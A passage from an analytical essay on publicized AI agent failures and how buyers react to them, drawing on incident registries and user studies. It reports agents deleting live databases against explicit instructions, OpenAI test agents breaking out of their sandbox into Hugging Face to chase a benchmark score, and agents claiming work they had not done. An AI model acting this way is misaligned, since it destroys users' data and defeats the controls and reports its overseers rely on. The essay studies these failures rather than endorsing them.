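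OpenAI has not described any deletion like those at SaaStr and PocketOS. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while exploring what it could do. But an intrusion is costly even if nothing is destroyed, and both companies brought in outside specialists to establish what the agents had reached.

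The first explanation was that the agents wanted to cheat. In late July, Fortune reported that they had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym. METR's analysis in August put more weight on the agents trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. On both accounts, the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, a good result on the test, by means OpenAI had tried to rule out.

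OpenAI also revised its account of how far the agents had gone. It first disclosed the break-in on 21 July, in a notice that it then updated several times (OpenAI, 2026). Philipp Dubach lists the changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other outside services, clarified that its Astra model had not been involved, and separated the break-in from incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular. Dubach considers these dated corrections a sign of healthy reporting, which seems right, although they mean that articles from July are unreliable on the details.

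The Hugging Face breach was first described as a sudden escape, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage of the same technical report traces the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the break-in. METR and Redwood examined only 7 to 13 July, so the public depends on what OpenAI has chosen to publish about its own mistakes in the earlier months.

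### Broad goals or broad access

The five cases differ more in what the agents could reach than in how broad their goals were.

| Case | Breadth of goal | Breadth of permissions | Who was harmed | Was it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | Narrow: answer a traveller's question | Narrow: give answers on the airline's website | One passenger | Yes, but payment took a ruling 15 months later |
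| Cursor's support bot, April 2025 | Narrow: answer a support email | Narrow: reply in the company's name | Customers who believed it, and Cursor | The policy yes, lost subscriptions less easily |
| Replit's agent at SaaStr, July 2025 | Fairly broad: build an app over nine days, with frequent instructions | Broad: change the live database | SaaStr | Yes, within about two days |
| Cursor's agent at PocketOS, April 2026 | Narrow: a routine task on a test copy | Broad by accident: a token with full account access | PocketOS, rental companies and their customers | The data yes, the disrupted weekend no |
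| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Narrow: solve set problems in a test | Narrow as intended, but the agents broke out | Hugging Face, other outside services and OpenAI | Access could be closed but not undone |

None of these agents had fully open-ended autonomy. Replit's agent came closest, but Lemkin was giving it instructions throughout the day, and his latest instruction was to change nothing.

Excessive access explains the two deletions fairly well. With a separate test database, Replit's agent could not have touched SaaStr's live records. A token limited to PocketOS's staging environment would probably have stopped Cursor's agent. Either company could have avoided the loss without replacing the agent, changing its goal or supervising it more closely.

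The PocketOS agent was doing an ordinary task with too much access, but its freedom to choose its own actions also contributed to the deletion. Abdelwahab points out that automated scripts had long used the same Railway interface, which carried out any valid request immediately. A script holding Crane's token would have managed only web domains. The token became dangerous when it was available to a program that could decide for itself that deleting storage was a sensible next step. A narrow goal offers little protection if the agent can choose how to pursue it, so requiring approval for each command might also have saved the database, provided someone read the request before approving it.

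The Hugging Face case fits the explanation even less well. OpenAI had restricted its agents' access, but they obtained more. Permission limits are only as secure as the software that enforces them, and these agents were being tested on finding weaknesses in software. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued the wrong things) as of security.

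The two customer-service bots made their errors using only their permission to speak for a company, so tighter database permissions would not have helped. Limiting the bots to approved wording, or having a person check their answers about policy, could have prevented both errors.

These cases don't show that open-ended goals are safe, because a short list of famous failures is very weak evidence about which kind of agent is riskier unless one also knows how many of each kind are in use. To take invented numbers, suppose companies run 100 agents on ordinary tasks for every one with open-ended autonomy, and the open-ended agent is ten times as likely to cause a famous mishap. Ordinary agents would still cause 10 out of every 11 famous mishaps. If the cases were independent, the chance that all five came from ordinary agents would be $(10/11)^5$, or about 62%.

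## Which failures become public and who is blamed

The public knows about the deleted databases at SaaStr and PocketOS because two founders posted about them. Other failures become public through courts, journalists or company statements, and each of these routes leaves something out.

### How a mishap reaches the public

Victims who post about a failure usually want something. Crane publicly tagged Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of learning about the deletion. The next day he posted a long account that ended by asking reporters to contact him. The publicity probably helped. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports Railway's Sarah Bedell as saying that Railway resolved the problem after Crane reached Cooper on X, and that much of the delay came from a support engineer who thought someone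 was already handling the ticket. Crane also had little to hide, because his customers had already found their bookings missing. A company whose agent had damaged records without any outsider noticing would have more reason to keep quiet.

A post written during a crisis also tends to describe it at its worst. Crane's post went up before Railway had recovered the data, and according to Leib it drew more than 6.8 million views. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes the missing months as a permanent loss.

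A court can check a victim's story against documents, but only if the victim sues and the company doesn't settle first. Rulings also come late and cover only what the two sides submit, which is why the Air Canada case did not establish what kind of program the chatbot was.

Journalists mostly work from what someone else has already disclosed. Coverage of PocketOS relied heavily on Crane's post, and CyberScoop learned about OpenAI's earlier warning signs from OpenAI's own technical report. Reporters also need a story that readers can follow, and an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds and then produces a written confession makes a better story than one that misfiles invoices for months.

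Companies sometimes publish accounts of their own failures, though by one estimate they report fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. They also choose what to include, as OpenAI did in its account of the months before the Hugging Face break-in.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Security researchers are another source of news about agents, and they often publicize weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Their work makes up more than half of the Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue that Kumar, HN and colleagues released in September 2026.

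The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and legal records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates reduced these to 487 records. Each record needed a web page that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation supporting it, and the team set aside 52 leads that lacked such support. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the first reviewer's labels, so nobody knows how often two people working independently would have agreed.

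Kumar and colleagues base their claims about agents' actions on 336 primary records, in which a generative AI system itself took the action. These records exclude, for example, self-driving vehicles and cases in which a person acted on a chatbot's bad advice.

The registry separates realized harm, where someone suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where researchers showed that harm was possible. Replit's deletion of SaaStr's data counts as realized harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. A paper about it called the exploit "real-world", but the registry classes it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

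Only 81 of the 336 primary records (24%) involve realized harm. That share depends heavily on which sources are included. A single research website supplied 75 of the records, none involving realized harm, and excluding that site raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

These figures are not failure rates, because the registry doesn't record how many agents were in use or how many tasks they performed. People also seldom report cases where a safeguard worked. If one vendor's agents appear in 30 records and another's in 5, the first vendor might have worse agents, more customers or a better system for disclosing problems.

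The registry's figures on autonomy are especially easy to misread. Harm appears in 8% of records where the agent acted as an assistant or needed approval, but in 54% of those where it was fully autonomous. The table sums Kumar and colleagues' published counts for the primary records. "From actual use" covers attacks seen in the wild and failures with no attacker, but not researchers' reports and demonstrations.

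| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | From actual use | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Needs approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The share of records involving harm rises with autonomy almost exactly in step with the share from actual use. Events in actual use usually enter the registry because they hurt someone, whatever the agent's autonomy, while researchers' demonstrations almost never hurt anyone. With the same mix of sources in each autonomy group, the harm shares in the full catalogue are 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the order of the table. More autonomy may well cause more harm, but that can't be determined from these records.

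All five authors work for Anaconda and declare that it sells agent-security products, so the company benefits if agent failures look common and serious. They repeatedly warn against treating their counts as rates, which runs against that interest, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether the interest influenced which events they looked for.

The registry covers almost five years but has only 34 primary records of harm with no attacker, which is what happened at SaaStr and PocketOS. Companies have almost certainly had many more such mishaps. Chandler cites a Centre for Long-Term Resilience count of 698 cases in six months in which AI systems took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. The two counts aren't comparable, partly because an agent can do something unrequested without harming anyone, but they show how much a catalogue's total depends on what it includes.

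### Why hiding failures can pay

Customers and the press can punish a vendor only for the failures they know about. A vendor can therefore reduce its expected penalty as much by keeping a failure out of the news as by preventing it.

The vendor in the earlier example expected mishaps to cost it \$625,000 a year in sales. It could halve the number of serious mishaps by spending \$200,000 on automatic backups, or halve the number that become public by spending \$50,000 on refunds that require the customer to stay silent. Either measure alone would save \$312,500, so the vendor would start with the refunds, which cost less. Backups would then save only half of the remaining \$312,500, or \$156,250, which is less than they cost. If the vendor couldn't make refunds conditional on silence, it would buy the backups.

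The main check on cover-ups is the risk of getting caught. Suppose a cover-up lowers the chance of exposure from 50% to 10%. The vendor still comes out ahead on average unless exposure after a cover-up costs more than five times as much as exposure without one. That might happen if buyers conclude that the vendor is hiding other failures. A vendor also can't count on odds as low as 10% if its engineers and customers all know what happened.

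Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, find signs of this behaviour in news coverage. They used a language model to extract the response to each failure from 9,705 articles about AI incidents, and found usable responses in 6,893. Some of these responses didn't fit an existing classification of ways to reduce AI risk, so the researchers added a category called "Avoidance & Denial". The articles can only include denials that failed to keep a story out of the press, so the count misses successful concealment.

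The same incentive can favour agents that hide their mistakes, even if nobody wants such agents. After a month's trial, a buyer may prefer an agent that reported three errors to one that reported ten, even though the second might have made fewer errors and reported all of them. Users also tend to rate the worst failures as the hardest to notice. At PocketOS, the missing bookings were obvious by the next morning. If the agent had changed the return date on one booking in a hundred instead, Crane might never have connected the resulting complaints to the agent.

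Vendors that disclose their failures can also look worse than those that don't. Kumar and colleagues note that vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible in their registry. A buyer who compared vendors by counting records, without knowing this, would choose the more secretive one.

### Who took the blame at PocketOS

The PocketOS failure had four obvious candidates for blame. Anthropic developed the model, Cursor sold the agent, Railway hosted the data, and PocketOS itself had stored a powerful access token in a file the agent could read.

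Crane called the deletion "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He promised to write separately about Anthropic's responsibility. Expecting vendors to reply that he should have bought a better model, he stressed that he had used Anthropic's flagship. But according to Chandler, Anthropic had replaced that model, Claude Opus 4.6, as its flagship in mid-April, before the deletion.

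He complained that Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails able to stop commands that could destroy a production environment. He considered Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they affected every customer with live data on its platform. He also argued that written instructions can only advise an agent, and that companies have to enforce limits in the systems that receive the agent's commands. Under that argument, companies in Railway's position bear most of the practical responsibility.

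Cooper's account of the deletion changed within days. He first replied to Crane that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Leib reports that by Wednesday Cooper was telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted a fully permission API token". Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog was more conciliatory, and Tom's Hardware read it as admitting some responsibility.

Baba Aissa (2026) reported in the French site Numerama's *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that online opinion had also turned against the customer, Crane. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

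Cooper, who said "granted," and Crane, who said "found," each left out their own company's mistake. Railway had made the most powerful token the easiest one to create, and PocketOS had left that token where an agent could find it.

ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that neither had made a public statement. Staying silent may have been sensible while Crane and Railway were criticizing each other.

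Readers who wanted to know which company to avoid got inconsistent answers. Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor belongs to a separate company, Anysphere. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists PocketOS as the deployer, and its *Railway API* page lists Railway's interface as an implicated system. Both entries are reasonable, but a buyer can't tell from either one which company to hold responsible.

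### What divided blame does to the penalty

Suppose a mishap like this one would cost Anthropic, Cursor and Railway a combined \$6 million in sales, and any one of them could prevent it for \$3 million. If buyers blame the three equally, each expects to lose \$2 million, so none of them pays for prevention. If buyers put two-thirds of the blame on Railway, it expects to lose \$4 million and fixes the problem. Buyers can motivate prevention even when they assign blame unfairly, as long as they concentrate it on a company that can act.

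Blaming the customer weakens the penalty further. If buyers think half the fault was Crane's, the three companies together lose only \$3 million, and even two-thirds of that is too little to make Railway act. Other buyers may also decide the story doesn't apply to them because they would never leave such a token lying around, although Crane himself hadn't known what his token could do.

Railway acted within days, while everyone was still arguing about who was responsible. The fix took little work, since Railway only had to extend an existing delay on deletions to requests from programs. Divided blame is a bigger obstacle when the precaution is expensive. For example, limiting an agent's autonomy could lose a vendor sales if customers are paying for that autonomy.

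Victims sometimes blame themselves. In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online course provider DataTalks.Club, described how Anthropic's Claude Code agent had deleted the company's production database. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" to run commands that could destroy systems. Grigorev added backups, daily tests of them and protection against deletion, but Chandler points out that none of his preventive measures changed the agent.

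Hosting companies also have an obvious reason to blame their customers. After a "rogue agent" used one of the isolated environments that Modal rents out for running code, the company's chief technology officer told Reuters that a customer had published an access point that anyone on the internet could use, and that Modal's own platform had not been compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). This account may be entirely accurate, but it also gives buyers no reason to leave Modal.

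The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) summarizes experiments in which consumers were more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm failed than when a person did. They also reacted less negatively when the algorithm had technological supervision. The research was about algorithms used in marketing, and a business that has lost its database may be much less forgiving.

### When one failure counts against other systems

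People can forgive the company involved in a failure and still become more suspicious of unrelated AI systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants in total, on how people react to government errors. Participants generalized from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people, an effect called algorithmic transference.

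In the first study, 205 online participants read an article based on a true story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would be to make wrong calculations. The average was 5.32 for algorithms and 4.84 for people.

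Two more studies used different articles about public benefits, and a fourth added information about how often such calculations are wrong in general.

| Participants | Algorithm's failure | Person's failure | Effect size ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people in computing and technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
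| 502 online workers, told the general error rate | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

The effect size $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. At $d = 0.35$, the average participant who read about an algorithm was more pessimistic than about 64% of those who read about a person. The effect is modest but consistent, and it was about as large among people in computing and technology, the participants most like buyers of coding agents, as in the general population.

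Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are. In the study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people at 4.46. This gap statistically accounted for most of the effect. Knowing more about AI made no measurable difference.

Every participant in these four studies read about a failure, so the ratings might partly reflect what participants already thought about algorithms. The fourth study reduces this concern by giving everyone the same general error rate. Another study reduces it further. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that the failing algorithm came from a varied group with little in common, the extra pessimism about algorithms disappeared. If that pessimism had come from a general dislike of algorithms, it should have persisted.

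Later work partly supports the result. In an experiment by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), *The AI Double Standard*, 720 people read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. This made them think worse of chatbots or human assistants as a group, with no significant difference between the two.

The difference appeared in a second experiment with 684 people, which gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. After the misconduct, participants thought worse of AIs in general but not of humans in general, even though they judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human.

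Deliberate sabotage is very different from an agent guessing wrongly about a storage volume, and thinking AI systems are immoral is different from refusing to buy one. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment somewhat closer to buying decisions. Participants worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks, and one algorithm's poor performance made them less willing to use unrelated ones. But none of these experiments asked companies to choose between agents with different degrees of autonomy, so applying the results to that choice takes some guesswork.

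People have better reason to generalize about agents than about benefit calculators. Longoni and colleagues doubt that government algorithms have much in common, because agencies build them separately or buy them from different contractors. Agents from different vendors, however, often run on the same few models. The agents that deleted data at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were different products, but both used Anthropic models. A buyer who learned about one deletion could reasonably become more careful with the other product, at least to the extent that the model contributed to the failure.

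The effect of a publicized failure on autonomy depends on which products buyers treat as alike. Suppose that, of a market's 100 users, 40 have a tool that only suggests changes (autonomy score 1), 40 have an agent that asks for approval (score 2) and 20 have an open-ended agent (score 4). The average user's score is 2. A widely reported mishap then makes 10 users leave the market.

- If buyers distrust all AI products equally, each loses a tenth of its users. Fewer people use open-ended agents, but the average score among remaining users is still 2. The vendors that had restricted their products lose customers at the same rate as the one that hadn't.
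- If buyers distrust open-ended agents as a category, all 10 departures come from that group. The average falls to about 1.8, and the more restricted products gain market share.

Spillover helps selection against autonomy in the second case, because a buyer can't escape the risk by moving to another vendor's open-ended agent.

Careful vendors can try to avoid sharing in the distrust by telling buyers that their agents are different. In the experiment by Longoni and colleagues, describing algorithms as varied was enough to remove the extra pessimism. But a vendor with poor safeguards can make the same claim just as easily, so buyers who want to reward restraint need some way to check it.

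## How buyers react to reported failures and to their own

Buyers react differently to failures reported in the news than to failures they encounter in their own use. Most experiments have studied failures that people saw for themselves. The earliest of these predate AI agents and used statistical forecasting formulas.

### Losing confidence after seeing a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In the first, 361 people played the part of a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would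 determine their pay for ten more students, at \$1 for each forecast that came close enough.

The model outperformed people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked American states by airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Most of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen its forecasts, although in one experiment this difference could have been due to chance.

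Participants were much more forgiving of themselves than of the model. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched the model make forecasts. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had not practiced and 2.47 among those who had, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

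If buyers treated agents this way, a vendor could lose many customers over a single visible mistake. But Dietvorst and colleagues only let people choose between a model and a person, while a company that has lost confidence in its agent can also keep it and restrict what it does.

The same researchers tested something closer to that option in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). The published version reports three experiments, and a longer manuscript describes four. In the manuscript's first experiment, 288 people forecast high school students' results on a maths test. They knew the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

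The amount of control people had over the forecasts hardly mattered. In another experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. Between 68% and 71% chose it when they could adjust them by 2, 5 or 10 percentiles, with no reliable difference between the three limits. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't reduce a typical error of 17.5 percentiles by much. People allowed to adjust by 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 5 on average. In the last experiment, the option to adjust forecasts also kept people from losing confidence in the model after it made mistakes.

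A vendor recovering from a scandal might therefore win buyers back with a small concession, such as a pause button, and leave the agent almost as autonomous as before. Requiring the agent to ask for approval only before deleting data would also restrict it very little, but it would remove one of the worst risks. The forecasting experiments can't show whether buyers would prefer that rule to a button that merely makes them feel in control.

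### When people prefer the machine

Later researchers found that people don't avoid algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, and point out that the best-known evidence of aversion comes from people who had just seen an algorithm err. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) also think people can overcome this aversion under the right conditions.

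Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 experimental results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI ($d = -0.21$). They think consumers' resistance changes quickly, depends heavily on context and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. Another review covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the decision needs to be personal, and that they are averse to it otherwise.

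Few buyers want a personal touch in database maintenance, so by Lu's account their choice should depend mostly on how capable they think the agent is. A publicized failure would then matter to the extent that it makes the agent seem less capable than the engineer who would otherwise do the work.

Old forecasting formulas also differ greatly from current AI systems, so a more recent experiment is a better guide to the size of the reaction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a \$0.50 reward if it drew the right diagram. The bids involved real money, and participants gained nothing by bidding more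 or less than the chance was worth to them.

The table compares the average bids with what the chance would be worth to someone who cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Value at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$0.45 | \$0.27 |
| 3 | \$0.35 | \$0.24 |
| 5 | \$0.25 | \$0.21 |

When a tool made five times as many errors, the average bid fell by only 22%, while the value calculated from the error rates fell by 44%. People bid less than the calculated value for the reliable tool and came closest to it for the worst one. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted they could do it well.

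Anthis and colleagues also expected people to punish failures on easy diagrams more than failures on hard ones. Easy failures did lower what participants expected of AI, but had no clear effect on how much they bid. Mishaps such as the one at SaaStr attract attention partly because a careful beginner would have avoided them, but people may find such a mistake ridiculous and still be willing to pay as much for the product.

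### Failures that agent users have lived through

The most direct evidence about agents comes from *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Georgia Tech. It covers delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want. For example, an agent might solve a problem by rewriting files it was told to leave alone. The term doesn't include cases where the agent can't solve the problem.

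The researchers began with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI tools, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They built a list of failure types from a small sample, then extended it with the help of a language model until no new types appeared, which left them with 23. A classifier then searched all the posts and found 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 of them. When the researchers checked the classifier against their own labels, it was rarely wrong about the failures it flagged but missed about a third of those present.

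The most common complaint, at 15.4% of the failures found, was that an agent kept running without making progress. The next most common were ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed plan (11.5%) and claiming to have done something it hadn't (10.3%). Five types of failure in which the agent overstepped its authority, for example by working outside the task or taking a serious step without asking, together made up about 14%. Only 1.2% of complaints concerned agents that asked for permission too often.

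Reddit users complained roughly 12 times as often that an agent had overstepped as that it had been too cautious. This might mean that they want agents to have less autonomy, but it could also mean that their agents seldom stopped to ask, perhaps because the users had turned approvals off. Mittal and colleagues warn that Reddit posts can't show how common each failure is, since people post about what annoys or surprises them.

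Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about agents departing from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents wasting time and money or stopping too early rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users gave agents larger tasks as the agents became better at following instructions. If so, these users delegated more even though they had complained about agents throughout the period.

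In July and August 2026, the researchers surveyed 73 people who used agents heavily, nearly half of them software engineers. Each person rated five of the 23 failure types, for a total of 365 sets of ratings. For each type, they read a definition and a story of about 150 words adapted from Reddit. In one story, an agent emptied a company's live database after saying that it would do nothing destructive without asking. Participants said whether they had experienced that type of failure, then rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards.

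Bypassing security controls discouraged people most, but even then the average participant was only slightly unlikely to delegate again. Average willingness was 2.14 after this failure and about 3.04 after the other types, on a scale where 2 means "slightly unlikely" and 3 means neither likely nor unlikely.

Bypassing security also had the highest seriousness rating, 4.24, just above leaking information at 4.14. Needless requests for permission were among the least serious failures, at 1.93. These users seem able to tolerate being asked too often, although the irritation may add up over hundreds of requests.

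Across the 23 types of failure, participants tended to rate the more serious ones as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exact opposites. Some of this correlation may come from who did the rating. As the next comparison shows, people who were only imagining a failure generally rated it both more serious and harder to notice, and the share of raters who had experienced the failure varied by type. Only 1 of 14 raters had experienced a leak of information, for example, while 15 of 17 had used an agent that gave in to them against the evidence.

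The table compares ratings from people who had not experienced a failure with ratings from people who had, after adjusting for differences between participants and between failure types.

| Had the rater experienced the failure? | Ratings | Seriousness | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 187 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| No, but found it plausible | 114 | 0.60 higher | 0.48 lower | 0.87 lower |
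| No, and found it implausible | 64 | 0.84 higher | 0.34 lower (could be chance) | 0.98 lower |

A difference of 0.87 is large on a five-point scale and suggests that reading about a failure discourages people more than experiencing one. That would favour reputational feedback, because most buyers only read about failures.

But the two groups rated different events. People who had experienced a type of failure rated their most recent case, which might have been a small nuisance. Everyone else read a story, in some cases an alarming one, and imagined it happening to them. The study also recruited people who delegate to agents about once a day or more, so it probably missed anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure. All of the ratings concern intentions or memories, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure.

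### What users change after a failure

Participants also described how they would work differently, or already did. The most common remedy, at 36% of those proposed, was to change the agent's instructions. Others were to restrict its permissions or check its work by hand. People tended to restrict permissions after an agent overstepped its authority, and to check its work after it misreported what it had done.

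One participant's agent changed far more code than the participant wanted. They threw away all the changes, redid the fix by hand, and afterwards spelled out the limits of each task and reviewed every change before accepting it. They still called the failure only slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again.

People who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to restrict the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards better instructions and more checking. This comparison is also weak because the two groups had different events in mind. If the pattern is real, publicity could push buyers towards giving agents less autonomy, and practical experience would then lead them to other remedies.

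Better instructions are also the least reliable of these remedies. At SaaStr and PocketOS, agents deleted data despite written rules against it. Users may prefer instructions because they take a minute to write and don't slow the agent down, whereas tighter permissions can stop it from finishing the job.

Users also have trouble remembering what went wrong. At the start of their survey, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants about a failure of their own. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together they named 14 of the 23 types. After reading the stories, at least one person recognized each type from experience. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A news story about someone else's mishap might similarly remind buyers of incidents they had shrugged off.

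### Descriptions, experience and the same piece of news

Mittal and colleagues compare their result to the description-experience gap, a pattern found in research on risky choices. People who read that something goes wrong 1% of the time tend to give that risk more weight than people who learn it from repeated trials.

Part of the gap comes from luck. If an agent causes serious damage in one session out of 1,000, a user who has run 300 sessions has a 74% chance of never having seen it happen ($0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$). Most of these users will think the agent is safer than it is, while an unlucky minority will think it is much more dangerous. Someone who reads the true figure makes neither mistake, although a vivid description may still lead them to give the risk too much weight.

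The comparison doesn't fit the survey perfectly, because research on the gap is about how much weight people give to a probability, whereas the survey asked how serious a failure was and whether people would delegate again. Participants with experience had also seen the failure happen, unlike the many users who have not yet encountered one.

Readers can also react differently to the same news without any error in reasoning. Suppose two people estimate the chance that an agent will cause serious damage in a session. Neither has seen it happen. The first has never used the agent and expects failures in 1% of sessions, holding this belief about as firmly as if it came from seeing one failure in 100 sessions. The second began with the same belief but has since run 1,000 sessions without trouble. Under a standard form of Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, each person's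 estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of sessions:

$$\text{non-user: } \frac{1}{100} = 1\% \qquad\qquad \text{user: } \frac{1}{1{,}100} \approx 0.09\%$$

Both then read about a mishap and count it as one more session that ended in failure:

$$\text{non-user: } \frac{2}{101} \approx 1.98\% \qquad\qquad \text{user: } \frac{2}{1{,}101} \approx 0.18\%$$

The news roughly doubles both estimates. If each person accepts a risk of up to 1.5%, the news deters only the non-user. It would take 16 such reports to raise the user's estimate above 1.5%.

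The example depends on counting the report as one session, and there are good arguments against that. Newspapers report the session in which an agent deletes a database, not the thousands in which it doesn't. If the non-user knew that the mishap was the only one in 10,000 sessions, the estimate would be $2/10{,}100$, or about 0.02%, and the report would be reassuring. Readers hardly ever know how many sessions there were, and those who don't take this into account will overestimate the risk.

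The user may be wrong to feel safe for a different reason, which is that a thousand clean sessions on test copies are weak evidence of what the agent would do with live data. If only 20 of the 1,000 sessions involved live data and the user counts only those, the report raises the user's estimate from 0.83% to 1.65%, which is above the limit.

This last case applies whenever a buyer considers giving an agent more autonomy than before. A company that has approved every command for a year knows a lot about the agent's suggestions but much less about how it behaves alone. Bad news should therefore affect that decision much as it would affect a non-user's. If so, publicity would do more to delay first purchases and increases in autonomy than to make existing users cut back, though only data on buyers' behavior can confirm this.

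A news story about an agent failure deters fewer buyers as more companies use agents without failures of their own. Bad publicity should therefore have its greatest effect on a new kind of agent, before many buyers have used it.

### Why many users carry on

The calculation above leaves out benefits, which can keep people using a product that often fails them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2025 interviews with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore about how AI fitted into their lives. Many felt that it had made them more capable, and errors did not noticeably reduce their use, even when the consequences were serious.

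Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she credited it with much larger improvements in her life, including help in leaving a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, got investment advice based on a made-up figure. He wasn't more careful afterwards, explaining that "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

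Sal's remark suggests a limit to how much reported failures affect demand. A report can change what people buy only if they learn something new from it, and someone who already expects a chatbot to be unreliable learns little from another error. Buyers of agents may also come to expect unreliability as they hear more stories about deleted databases.

Other participants reacted in ways that wouldn't reduce autonomy either. When ChatGPT couldn't solve a problem, a salesman called Teddy switched to DeepSeek, a rival chatbot, which solved it at once. Participants with little confidence in their own judgment sometimes blamed themselves when the AI performed badly.

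The interviews are limited evidence about agents. Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who used chatbots every day, so nobody in the sample had quit after an error. Google, which sells its own chatbot, funded the research, and most of the researchers worked either there or at the firm that helped run the interviews. In the earlier inequality for buyers, the participants had a large benefit and a relatively small $L$, because a typical error led to an annoying evening. $L$ would be much larger for a company that could lose its order history.

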